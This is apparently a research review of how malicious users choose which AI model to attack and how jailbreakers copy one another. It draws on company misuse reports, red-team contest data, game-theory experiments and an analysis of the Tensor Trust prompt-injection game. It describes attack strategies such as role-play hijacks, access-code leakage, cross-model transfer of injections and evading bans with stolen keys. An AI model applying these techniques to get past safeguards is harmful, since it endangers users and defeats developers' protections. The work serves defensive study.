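AI companies' misuse reports describe people who do have a use for the output. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs, here without permission).

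Many of the requests in these cases would look harmless on their own. Anthropic attributes an influence operation in the Central African Republic to a Russian-speaking operator, who had Claude write employment contracts, job descriptions and a scheme for scoring staff articles. A red-teamer looking for forbidden outputs would be unlikely to think of asking for a job description. The harm came from the operator's radio station, which passed off Russian state propaganda as local journalism.

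The same case shows that an attacker's goal can change partway through. When Claude objected that the scoring scheme rewarded political loyalty, the operator changed only the strategy, relabelling that criterion in neutral terms and continuing to use it. Naming real people as militants could have led the security forces to act against them, and when Claude refused to do it, the operator gave up part of the original goal and switched to stories with anonymous sources. An evaluation that fixes the goal in advance would record that switch simply as a failed attack.

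### Systems outside the contests

Contests leave out some of the reasons malicious users have for choosing a system, such as price, convenience and the risk of a ban. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters who, while breaking into companies, found AI keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a model and bill the customer for its use. The criminals moved their own work onto the stolen keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist who broke into the systems of European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. When an attacker uses a stolen key, its owner is billed and appears responsible. These attackers' choice of AI system depended partly on which accounts they could get hold of.

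Some attackers may not have known which model they were using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude credentials to resell.

In the report, Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, and it points to the extra safeguards on them. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, lacked access to the stronger ones, or avoided detection.

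People who are banned may return to the same company's models. Anthropic found influence operators who reached Claude using rotated accounts, foreign phone numbers and third-party services that hid their location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption.

That operation also used other companies' models. It had ChatGPT write prompts apparently intended for video generators, and OpenAI notes that more and more of the groups it disrupts seem to combine several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same of a Chinese influence operator, and adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In the video example, the operators used more than one model because they needed one for text and another for video, not because a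 model had refused a request.

A company can't easily see when an attacker moves to another model after a refusal. If ChatGPT refuses someone who then gets the answer elsewhere, OpenAI's logs show only the refusal, just as they would if the person had given up. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make the problem worse, because people can run them on private computers where the developer can't ban accounts or read logs. In the 2026 contest, the open-weight models were generally easier to attack than Claude or GPT models, so they would be an obvious choice after a refusal. Counts of banned accounts don't measure how many people switch to them. Google can see somewhat more because its security consultants investigate break-ins at other companies, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations as well as on Gemini. The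 investigations could reveal attackers who never used Gemini, but only if their victims noticed the break-in and called Google.

These reports include only cases that somebody detected and the companies chose to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them for being notable and new. Anthropic also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its automated safeguards and investigators had to find those accounts first. They have many more chances to detect someone who uses one model for weeks than someone who tries a request once and leaves, so these reports probably make attackers look more loyal to a single model than they are.

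### One output or one model

The meaning of a model's attack success rate depends on whether the attacker can switch to another model. One attacker might want a particular output from any model, while another has to beat Claude Opus 4.5. We can compare their chances by assuming that each gets five attempts and succeeds at the contest's average rate per attempt, which was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

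| Attacker | How they use five attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Has to beat Claude Opus 4.5 | All on Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Wants the output, doesn't know which model is weak | One on each of the five models | 15% |
| Wants the output, knows which model is weak | All on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that every model could supply the output. If Anthropic halved the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, the first attacker's chance of success would also halve, the second's would barely change, and the third's would stay the same. If Google instead made Gemini 2.5 Pro unbreakable, the third attacker would switch to Kimi K2 and still succeed 22% of the time. A developer can therefore make its own model much safer while doing little to stop people who only want the output.

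The argument is weaker when few models can do the job. Any model can write an insult, but a criminal who wants an AI agent to break into a company needs one that is good at it, and the most capable models may also be among the best defended. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, saying he wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but he did not get it. Distillation also ties an attacker to one model, because a company that wants to copy Gemini has no use for another model's answers. Google (2026) reports frequent attempts of this kind by private companies around the world. Hobbyists may choose a model because it is well defended, since there is more glory in breaking a model that no one else has broken.

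In indirect prompt injection, the attacker often chooses a victim and has to accept whatever model the victim uses. The author who hides an instruction in his own review wants the library's chatbot to recommend his book, but he may not know which company's model it runs on, so he would like an attack that works on all of them. To see how common such attacks are, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, highlights the same one-way pattern.

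Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that anyone who breaks the most robust model can probably break the rest. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only 44 attacks, and participants were free to develop an attack on weaker models before trying it on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the 44 may have worked on other models because they were refined there. Even so, the hardest model is a sensible place to test an attack meant for unknown targets, but a waste of time for someone who only wants one piece of information.

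## What do laboratory experiments show about how attackers distribute their attacks?

Most controlled evidence on how people distribute attacks comes from economics and research on guards, poachers and computer networks. No published experiment appears to have paid people to choose between AI models after telling them how robust each one was. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed let people choose between models but hid the models' names.

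Laboratory experiments have an advantage over contests and chat logs because the experimenter sets each target's value and records every choice, including the choice not to attack.

### One success is enough

A developer has to block every way of jailbreaking its model, but an attacker needs only one that works. Economists call a system with this property a weakest-link network. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) had students play a game with the same structure. Their 2018 paper of the same title describes the experiment again and breaks down the attackers' behavior in more detail.

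The players were 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four targets without seeing each other's choices. The instructions called the targets boxes and never mentioned attacking. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker won 40 tokens (80 in half of the rounds) for taking at least one. Neither player could spend more than their own prize, and both lost whatever they spent. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, half of them as the attacker. Students received $20 each, adjusted by their gains or losses in four randomly chosen rounds, at 26 tokens to the dollar. They earned $25 on average for about 80 minutes.

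Half of the students played under an auction rule, in which whoever put more tokens on a target won it, with ties going to the defender. The others played under a lottery rule. If the attacker put $a$ tokens on a target and the defender put $d$ on it, the attacker took it with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+d}.$$

Ten tokens against 30 would therefore always lose in the auction, but would win a quarter of the time in the lottery.

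The best way to attack depends on the rule. In the auction, a sensible defender varies the strength of each defence unpredictably. If each defence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40 tokens, an attack with 10 tokens succeeds a quarter of the time. If the attacker splits the 10 tokens evenly between two targets, each attack succeeds an eighth of the time. A second success earns nothing, so the pair wins the prize a quarter of the time only if the two attacks never succeed together. Splitting the tokens therefore can't help and will usually hurt. The theory predicts an attack on one random target or, with the 40-token prize, sometimes no attack.

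In the lottery, the first few tokens on a target buy more than the next few. With the 40-token prize, theory predicts that the defender will put 16.1 tokens on every target and the attacker 3.2. The attacker then wins the prize with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{16.1}{3.2+16.1}\right)^4 \approx 0.52.$$

If the attacker put the same 12.8 tokens on one target, the probability would be only 0.44. An attacker in the lottery should therefore attack all four targets equally.

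| Rule and attacker's prize | No target | One target | Two or three | All four | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 tokens | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | One (80%) or none (20%) |
| Auction, 80 tokens | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | Always one |
| Lottery, 40 tokens | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | Always all four |
| Lottery, 80 tokens | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | Always all four |

In the 2010 version, Kovenock and colleagues summarise these results as attackers striking a single random target more than 80% of the time in the auction and almost 45% of the time in the lottery. However, the auction figure includes rounds in which the attacker stayed out, while the lottery figure doesn't. If we count only attacks on exactly one target, the figures are 61% to 70% for the auction and 44% to 46% for the lottery, so the rules made a difference of about 20 percentage points rather than 35.

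Surprisingly, attackers in the lottery concentrated on one target nearly half the time, when they should have attacked all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the students noticed one success was enough and simply put everything on one target. This habit would look like perfect play in the auction, so the auction results are weak evidence that the students had worked out the theory.

Attacking a single target earned less than spreading tokens carefully across all four, but about as much as spreading them the way people actually did. Kovenock and colleagues compared earnings by matching each attack with a random defence from the same rounds. They first left out attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount. With the 40-token prize, attacks on one target then earned an average of 3.8 tokens and attacks on all four earned 6.7. When they included the heavy spenders, the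 averages fell to 2.8 and 3.1, because many of the attackers who spread their tokens also overspent. With the 80-token prize, single-target attacks earned slightly more than attacks on all four.

The stakes were also tiny. Against the predicted defence in the 40-token lottery, the best attack on a single target earns about 5.3 tokens, while the best attack overall earns 7.8. The difference is worth about ten cents, and each round had only a one-in-ten chance of counting towards a student's pay, so a student who worked out the better strategy could expect to gain about a cent per round. People might think harder if thousands of dollars were at stake.

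Doubling the prize had a clearer effect. Attackers stayed out of fewer rounds under both rules, and their average spending per target rose from 4.4 tokens to nearly 8. They also spent more than the theory predicted in all four versions of the game. In the auction with the smaller prize, attackers lost an average of 4.5 tokens per round and attacked in 72% of rounds, although they could have avoided any loss by staying out. Kovenock and colleagues mention the possible explanation that people enjoy winning for its own sake, which would also fit hobbyists who spend an afternoon jailbreaking a chatbot for an answer they can't use.

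### When the attacker can see the defences

The Purdue attackers had to guess which defences were weak. *Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2015) studied an attacker who sees how heavily two targets are defended before choosing one to attack. The chance of success follows the lottery rule.

Suppose the attacker has 10 tokens and sees defences of 10 and 12 tokens. An attack has a 50% chance of success against the first and 45% against the second, so if the prizes are equal, a perfectly rational attacker will always choose the first. Each defender therefore wants to spend slightly more than the other, because that is enough to make the attacker choose the other target. In theory, the defenders end up spending most of what the targets are worth.

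Defenders who form an alliance have no reason to outspend each other, so the theory predicts that they will spend less and earn more, even though an attack becomes more likely to succeed. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012), an earlier account of the work, reported that alliances did earn defenders more in the laboratory, but successful attacks became less likely, contrary to the prediction. In the 2015 account, Deck and colleagues call behaviour "generally consistent" with the predicted changes, which allows for that exception. They add that attackers spent too much, as attackers often do in such games.

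Attackers are in a similar position when they have read that one company's model is easier to jailbreak than another's. Each company gains by making its model slightly harder to break than its rival's, even if the attacker still gets the output. However, the arms race in the theory depends on attackers always acting on a small difference, and people are less consistent than that. Psychologists in Leiden and Zurich, including Scheepers, reanalysed nine attacker-defender experiments with a total of 650 participants. The participants' behaviour varied considerably from trial to trial, and attackers' behaviour varied more than defenders'.

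### Choosing better options more often

Quantal response is a way of putting this inconsistency into a formula. If option $i$ has an expected payoff of $U_i$, an attacker chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda U_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda U_j)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the attacker responds to differences in payoff. The table shows how an attacker would choose among three targets with payoffs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

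| $\lambda$ | Payoff 0.6 | Payoff 0.3 | Payoff 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker ignores payoffs, and as $\lambda$ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. Only differences between payoffs matter, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the attacker's choice probabilities. $\lambda$ also depends on the payoff units. A $\lambda$ of 5 for payoffs in dollars becomes 0.05 for the same payoffs in cents, so a value from one experiment can be used in another only if their payoffs are on a common scale.

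Attackers reveal more about their preferences when they choose inconsistently. If they always chose the best target, their attacks would show only which target they liked most. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, point out that attackers who follow quantal response eventually reveal how they rank all the targets.

*Beyond Best Response* acknowledges a well-known weakness of the formula, which is that it assumes attackers judge each option independently of the others. If we added an exact copy of the best target in the table, the formula would predict at $\lambda = 5$ that the original and the copy together receive 87% of attacks, up from 77%, and that the worst target's share falls from 6% to under 4%, even though the copy gives the attacker no new opportunity. For jailbreaks, an analyst has to decide whether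 to count ten similar role-play templates as one option or ten, and the prediction depends on that choice.

Random error also explains the Purdue lottery poorly, though not for the reason Kovenock and colleagues give in the 2010 version. They argue that noise can't account for the single-target attacks because ignoring a target is a costly mistake. They say the chance of taking a target rises infinitely steeply with the first token, but this is false if the defender has spent anything on it. The slope at zero is $1/d$, where $d$ is the defender's spending on the target, so against 16.1 tokens the first token adds about six percentage points. By the predicted figures, an attacker who skips one of the four targets loses less than one token. The 2018 version omits their argument.

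Their conclusion still seems right, for a simpler reason. Students put tokens on exactly one target in 44% of rounds, but only 160 of the 135,751 ways to place up to 40 whole tokens on four targets do that. Someone who made random errors around the best allocation would very rarely pick one of those 160, so a rule of thumb explains the students' choices better than random errors do.

### Weights for guards, rewards and penalties

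In a security game, a target with reward $R$, penalty $P$ (a negative number) and coverage $x$, the probability that a guard is there, has an expected payoff of $(1-x)R + xP$. Working this out for 24 targets takes a lot of arithmetic. A variant called subjective utility quantal response assumes that people do something easier and just add up the three numbers, giving each a weight:

$$U_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i.$$

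An analyst fits the weights and puts $U_i$ into the quantal response formula. The analyst does not need to estimate $\lambda$ separately, because the weights absorb it.

In the version that uses expected payoff, extra coverage deters attackers more at a target with a large reward, since they have more to lose by being caught there, whereas in the variant, ten extra percentage points of coverage make every target less attractive by the same amount. De Nittis and Trovò report that the variant predicts people's choices more accurately. They also note that researchers fit the weights to a whole population because they rarely have enough choices from one person to fit individual weights.

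Perrault and colleagues tested methods based on this variant using choices that Nguyen and colleagues had collected for a 2013 study, in which people played the attacker in games with either 8 targets and 3 guards or 24 targets and 9 guards. The dataset has 44 games of each size, with 30 to 45 attacks per game. The larger games have fewer than two attacks per target, which is far too few to estimate each target's attractiveness separately, but a model with a handful of weights can be fitted to data from all the games together.

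The fitted weight on coverage was −8.23, so ten extra percentage points of coverage multiplied the odds that people would attack a target rather than another one by $\exp(-0.823)$, or about 0.44. Perrault and colleagues used a weight of −4 for their simulated attackers, which they also considered similar to the weights in human experiments. With that weight, the same extra coverage multiplies the odds by 0.67, so the two weights give a defender different estimates of how much an extra guard would deter attacks on a target.

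Sometimes the fitted weight doesn't even have the right sign. De Nittis and Trovò describe later experiments, with a poaching theme, in which the weight on coverage came out positive every time. Taken literally, people were attracted to guards. In fact they avoided the most heavily guarded places and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers' remedy was to replace the stated coverage $x$ with

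$$f(x) = \frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma} + (1-x)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\delta$ and $\gamma$ control the height and shape of the curve. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, values chosen here for illustration, a 20% chance of meeting a guard counts as 6% and an 80% chance counts as 94%. The curve that fitted the data had this general shape, so people seemed to underrate low and moderate risks and overrate high ones. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people handle risk, suggests the opposite.

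A positive weight could also appear if defenders put guards on the targets that attackers like most and the model doesn't fully capture what makes those targets attractive. Anyone comparing how often people attack different AI models would face the same difficulty.

*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* reports that researchers haven't agreed on which account of human error is right. One account, anchoring theory, holds that people see probabilities as more equal than they are. If a guard spends 90% of the time at one site and 10% at another, an attacker might perceive this as 70% and 30%. That attacker chooses the best site based on mistaken probabilities, whereas an attacker in the quantal response model knows the true probabilities but chooses inconsistently. With a few dozen attacks per game, both accounts may fit the data reasonably well.

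A more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a better defence. Perrault and colleagues trained one model to predict people's attacks and another to produce the patrol that would serve the defender best. On the human data, the second model's predictions were 2% to 20% worse by a standard measure of error, but its patrols were better in most settings. The improvement was statistically significant in the games with 24 targets and borderline in those with 8. Simulations suggested that this was because the second model made its larger errors on targets that mattered little to the defender.

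Neither model could capture everything that might have affected people's choices. Perrault and colleagues mention a target's position on the screen and people's learning over time.

### Biases in skilled attackers

Professional hackers might choose more carefully than students dividing tokens among boxes. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a defender could exploit the mistakes of people with hacking skills. They asked 61 participants to break into a simulated small-business network over two days and steal valuable data. All the participants had passed a cybersecurity test that about two-thirds of test-takers passed. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only route to the most protected data.

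For 41 of the participants, the researchers had planted what they call cognitive triggers along that route, each targeting a particular bias. A decoy file with "passwords" in its name might attract people who go for whatever looks familiar, and accounts with names like an administrator's might fool people who don't check what the accounts can do. Other triggers targeted loss aversion (caring more about losses than about equal gains) and the sunk-cost fallacy (persisting with something because of the effort already put in). The other 20 participants attacked the same network without triggers.

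People who faced triggers made less progress into the network (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the true route (p = 0.003). They also set off more alerts in the network's intrusion-detection software. One trigger, which targeted loss aversion, had a particularly strong effect. It tempted participants with quick but risky options that wasted their time.

The result for progress barely meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result for commands is much stronger. The groups also took part at different times. The first trigger group attacked in the summer of 2024, the control group that November and December, and the second trigger group in early 2025, after the researchers made technical improvements.

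The experiment supports the claim that planted objects divert skilled people, but gives weaker support to the claim that the triggers worked by exploiting biases. Even a perfectly rational hacker should open a file that seems to contain passwords, and would lose time if it were a decoy. Comparing a network with triggers to one without can't separate this lost time from the effect of a bias. That would require a third group facing decoys that were just as believable but didn't target any bias. The experiment also doesn't show how skilled attackers would divide their time between several real targets.

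### When the defender misjudges the attacker

A defender has to choose a strategy without knowing how rational the attacker is. *Beyond Best Response* uses simulations of two networks with real software vulnerabilities to estimate how much a defender loses by misjudging the attacker's rationality. The defender decides where to put honeypots, which are decoys that trap intruders, and the attacker picks one machine to attack. One defence was designed for a perfectly rational attacker and the other for an attacker who follows quantal response. The simulations tested both against attackers who didn't match the defender's assumptions, including some with a different $\lambda$ and some who followed another rule altogether.

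The defence based on quantal response did better than the other defence in all 144 scenarios with a mistaken defender and in all 25 variations of the game's settings. The advantage ranged from 46% to 175%. The researchers had expected it to win by spreading decoys over more machines, but when they assumed a moderately rational attacker, the two defences were almost the same.

Most of the advantage came from ties. Suppose two servers are equally attractive to an attacker, but the defender loses 1 point if the attacker hits the first and 3 points if the attacker hits the second. The usual theory of security games assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose whichever is better for the defender, so it predicts a loss of 1 point. If the attacker instead chooses at random with equal probability, the defender loses 2 points on average. Real networks have many ties because they contain copies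 of the same machine. In one of the simulated networks, nine machines were tied under the strategy that assumed perfect rationality, and that assumption understated the defender's loss by about 17 points.

In the simulations, the defender did worst against a moderately confused attacker, with $\lambda$ at about 0.5, rather than against the most rational one. One likely reason is that the two sides valued the machines differently, so an attacker who always took the machine that was best for himself didn't always hurt the defender most. Anyone designing a worst-case test therefore has to specify whether "worst" refers to the attacker's gains or the defender's losses.

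The attackers were simulated, so the percentages show how much a defender could lose if people behaved as assumed, but they aren't evidence that people do. MATCH, an alternative that De Nittis and Trovò describe, limits the defender's loss from any deviation from the attacker's best choice to a multiple of the attacker's own loss. If the multiple is two, an attacker who gives up 1 point by choosing badly can reduce the defender's payoff by at most 2 points. This protects against many kinds of mistake without predicting which ones people will make.

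### From tokens to prompts

The Purdue attackers had to place all their tokens at once, and never got any back. A jailbreaker can send a message to one chatbot, read the refusal, and try another a minute later. The students' preference for a single target may therefore be a poor guide to how a jailbreaker distributes attacks over an afternoon, since someone who concentrates on one chatbot at a time could still try ten in that period. *Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) does study attacks made in sequence, using a game of siege.

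Unpopular options also matter more when attackers can easily make many attempts. The attacker who chooses between three options with probabilities of 77%, 17% and 6% is unlikely to try the third on a single attempt, but has a 48% chance of trying it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in fifty. These figures assume that each choice is independent of the last. People who have just failed with their favourite option may turn to the others sooner.

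In a security game, an attacker who meets a guard is penalized, whereas a jailbreaker who fails usually gets a polite refusal and may have to fail many times before the company bans the account. How heavily people weigh penalties in a poaching game is therefore a poor guide to how much refusals deter jailbreakers. The players in Nguyen and colleagues' games also saw the exact coverage of each target, but jailbreakers have to judge a model's robustness from social media and their own attempts.

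Unknown payoffs are a more serious problem for quantal response. Suppose that a company's records show people attacking its model A three times as often as its model B. According to the formula,

$$\lambda (U_A - U_B) = \ln 3 \approx 1.1.$$

Perhaps A is worth $10 more to them than B and they respond only weakly to money, or perhaps it is worth only $1 more and they respond ten times as strongly. The records fit both explanations. Suppose the company improves A's safeguards, so that attacking it is worth $2 less. In the first case, people will still attack A more than twice as often as B. In the second, they will attack B three times as often as A. The company needs to know which to expect before it decides where to work next, but it can't tell from a count of past attacks.

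The directions of the laboratory effects seem more likely to hold for attacks on AI models than the exact numbers. Larger prizes probably attract more attempts on AI models too, and jailbreakers probably favour the options they think are best but don't always choose them. But the weight of −8.23 on coverage and the 44% rate of single-target attacks each come from a particular game with particular stakes.

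The missing experiment wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers could offer people a sum of money for extracting a harmless secret, such as the name of the murderer in a novel, from one of several models. Participants would choose which model to attack after being told how often earlier attackers had succeeded against each one. Researchers could then change the payment for one model to measure how readily people switch for an extra dollar, and charge a few cents per message to measure how much their choices depend on attempts being free.

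## How do attackers learn from success and copy one another?

The quantal response formula takes each option's payoff as given, but a jailbreaker usually has to learn what works by trying it or watching other people. The most detailed record of this learning comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players robbed one another's accounts and could read every attack made on their own accounts.

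### A bank guarded by a language model

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built the game *Tensor Trust* to collect prompt injections. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, and the model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. Another player tries to rob the account by submitting a text, which the game inserts between the two instructions. The attacker can't see the instructions or the code.

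An attack succeeds only if the model replies with just "access granted", ignoring capitalization and surrounding punctuation. The attacker then takes 10% of the account's balance, or 5% if the owner wrote no closing instruction. If the attack fails, the owner earns a small reward. In a hijack, the attacker gets the model to grant access without the code. Attackers can also trick the model into revealing the code and then enter it themselves.

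Every account has a history of attacks, with the full text of each attack, the model's reply, the result and the money transferred. The designers wanted players to use this history to repair their defences, and expected them to reuse good attacks. Toyer and colleagues found that players took apart the attacks that had beaten them and combined the pieces. Strategies came in waves over the first nine weeks. Most players began with direct requests, moved on to a role-play in which the model was a talking door, and then turned to a rare string of characters that GPT-3.5 handled badly.

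Waves alone don't prove that players copied each other. Somebody had already posted online about the rare string, so many players may have read the same post.

### Received and unreceived attacks

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, tried to isolate what players copied from their own attack histories. They analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

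Chen and colleagues compared different texts for the same player at the same moment, because active players both receive and send more attacks, which would make a comparison between players who had and hadn't received an attack misleading. Whenever a player received a text for the first time, the researchers picked up to five others that the player had never used and did not receive in the next two weeks. These had circulated in the previous 24 hours among accounts with similar balances and the same guarding model. The researchers then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within seven days. To avoid counting the use of stolen passwords as a strategy, they excluded texts under 40 characters and any that contained the player's own access code.

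| Text | Number | Player used it on others within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Received, and it succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Received, and the model leaked the code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Received, and it nearly succeeded | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Circulated, but never reached the player | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

Players who copied a successful attack did it quickly. Of the reuse that happened within two weeks, 81% came on the first day.

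The same text often beat one player's defence and failed against another's, which let Chen and colleagues separate the effect of success from the quality of the writing. After also adjusting for the defence and for who had sent the attack, they found that a success raised the chance of reuse by 7.3 percentage points over a failure.

Players also reused texts from failed attacks. Failures were so common that, going by the percentages in the table, about 1,550 cases of reuse followed them, slightly more than the 1,380 or so that followed successes. Many of the texts reused after failures may have been popular ones that players knew from elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues held the text and its popularity constant, players were no more likely to reuse a failed attack than one they had never received.

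### Copying what pays

Researchers who study how behaviour spreads distinguish several rules for deciding what to copy. In payoff-biased copying, people copy what they have seen work, while in conformist copying they copy what is common. People might also copy whatever looks successful without checking whether it worked.

Tensor Trust's strict scoring separates attacks that succeeded from attacks that only looked successful. If the model replied "Access Granted! How can I assist you today?", the attacker got nothing, because the reply contained extra words. Chen and colleagues call this a near-miss. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 near-miss replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Players reused near-misses about as rarely as failures. After adjustment, the difference from failures was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from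 −1.6 to 0.7. If players had copied what looked successful, they should have reused near-misses almost as often as successes.

The game scored a leaked code as a failure, but in 68% of cases the attacker entered the code within an hour and took the money. Players reused 9.5% of the leaking texts that were followed by a theft, compared with 3.0% of those that were not.

After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the hour, almost always with a different text. The victim may have ignored the near-miss only because they then had a better text to copy. But this can't fully explain the near-miss result, because players were also no more likely to reuse near-misses than failures when no break-in followed.

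The evidence for payoff-biased copying is weaker for ideas than for exact wording. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical texts into families and checked whether players who had never used a family began to use other texts from it. A success raised the chance of this by 2.6 points and a near-miss by 2.2, which is nearly the same. Players seem to have understood that a near-miss was useless as written but might work with a few changes, so counts of exact copies underestimate how much people learned from attacks that failed.

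The figures show little evidence of conformist copying. Players were less likely to reuse a given text when more people were using it. This could be because the keenest copiers already had the text by then, so I would not draw strong conclusions without an experiment.

A third of the players who reused an attack turned it on the person who had sent it, and the rest used it only on third parties, so revenge doesn't seem to have been the main motive.

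### Who copied, and how much it helped

In 61% of cases, the player who received an attack text attacked nobody in the following week, and so had no chance to reuse it. Players were equally likely to attack after losing money to a successful attack as after a failed one. Among those who did attack, though, a successful attack on their account raised the chance that they reused its text by 31 percentage points.

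Reuse came mainly from people who were already attacking. A success raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points for players who had made no attacks in the week before, compared with 17.4 points for those who had made 50 or more. Only six of the 3,244 players who attacked others made their first attack with a text they had received. The overall figure of 10.0% is an average over many people who had stopped playing and a smaller group who copied a lot.

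Chen and colleagues also traced the origins of the texts used in 18,817 successful hijacks. In 23.2% of these hijacks, the attacker had received the text before first using it. Such second-hand texts made up 8.9% of attempts but succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Some texts passed from victim to victim, in chains of up to seven players.

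Without copying, the number of successes would probably have fallen by less than 23.2%, because the copiers would have tried something else. If those other attempts had succeeded at the 4.1% rate, the total would have fallen by about 17%. The real drop would probably have been smaller still, since the most active attackers may well have been better than average at writing their own texts.

### Repairs

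The attack history also helped defenders. Owners returned within a week after 27% of the 12,531 break-ins that Chen and colleagues followed. Of those who returned, 78% put a changed defence in place within the week, usually by rewriting their instructions. In 45% of cases the owner also used the attack, or a close variant, against somebody else. (This is much higher than 10.0% because it includes variants and leaves out owners who never came back.)

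To test whether the repairs worked, the researchers looked at later attacks from the family that had caused each break-in. These attacks succeeded against the account 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. Against other players, the same families' success rate went from 25% to 26%, so the attacks had not become less effective in general. A stricter comparison used only the 203 break-ins where the family attacked both the repaired account and other accounts, before and after the change. In those cases, success against the repaired account fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders (95% interval 13 to 36 points).

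The repairs look fairly narrow. When Chen and colleagues counted only the exact text used in a break-in, the relative fall was 47.4 points. It was 37.8 points with a strict definition of a family and 16.5 with a loose one. Each figure comes from a somewhat different set of break-ins, but the pattern suggests that a defender who blocks one text remains exposed to reworded versions of it.

### How far the game resembles jailbreaking

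The study didn't randomly assign attacks to players, so it can't prove that receiving a text caused players to reuse it. The logs don't show whether players opened their attack histories, and players could also talk outside the game. If friendship with attackers explained the reuse, victims should also have used their attackers' other texts more often than the rest of the texts in circulation. Chen and colleagues found that they did not. This makes general friendship an unlikely explanation, though a friend could still have passed on one particular text.

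The same person might also have owned two accounts. A success raised the chance of reuse by 8.8 points over a text the player had not received. This effect fell to 7.5 points when the researchers dropped every case of reuse within ten minutes, and to 5.4 when they dropped pairs of players who often attacked each other.

The exact percentages depend on the game. Players competed for virtual money, and the accounts ran on GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, all 2023 models. Many of the most copied texts used long blocks of repeated characters, which exploited a quirk of GPT-3.5. The rules also restricted copying. Toyer and colleagues noticed leading players reusing the same attacks on weak accounts, so they made anyone who attacked a lower-ranked player obey extra restrictions, such as writing without vowels.

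A bigger difference is that Tensor Trust players knew exactly what had worked. Most jailbreakers are never attacked themselves. They read posts by people who say a prompt works but may be boasting or using a different model. Nearly all the experts Yu and colleagues watched imitated known prompts, so people clearly copy under these conditions, but they must sometimes copy prompts that don't work.

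### Prompts shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, provide the fullest early record of this sharing. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. The prompts came from 803 identifiable accounts. Of these, 79% shared only one prompt, but 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each.

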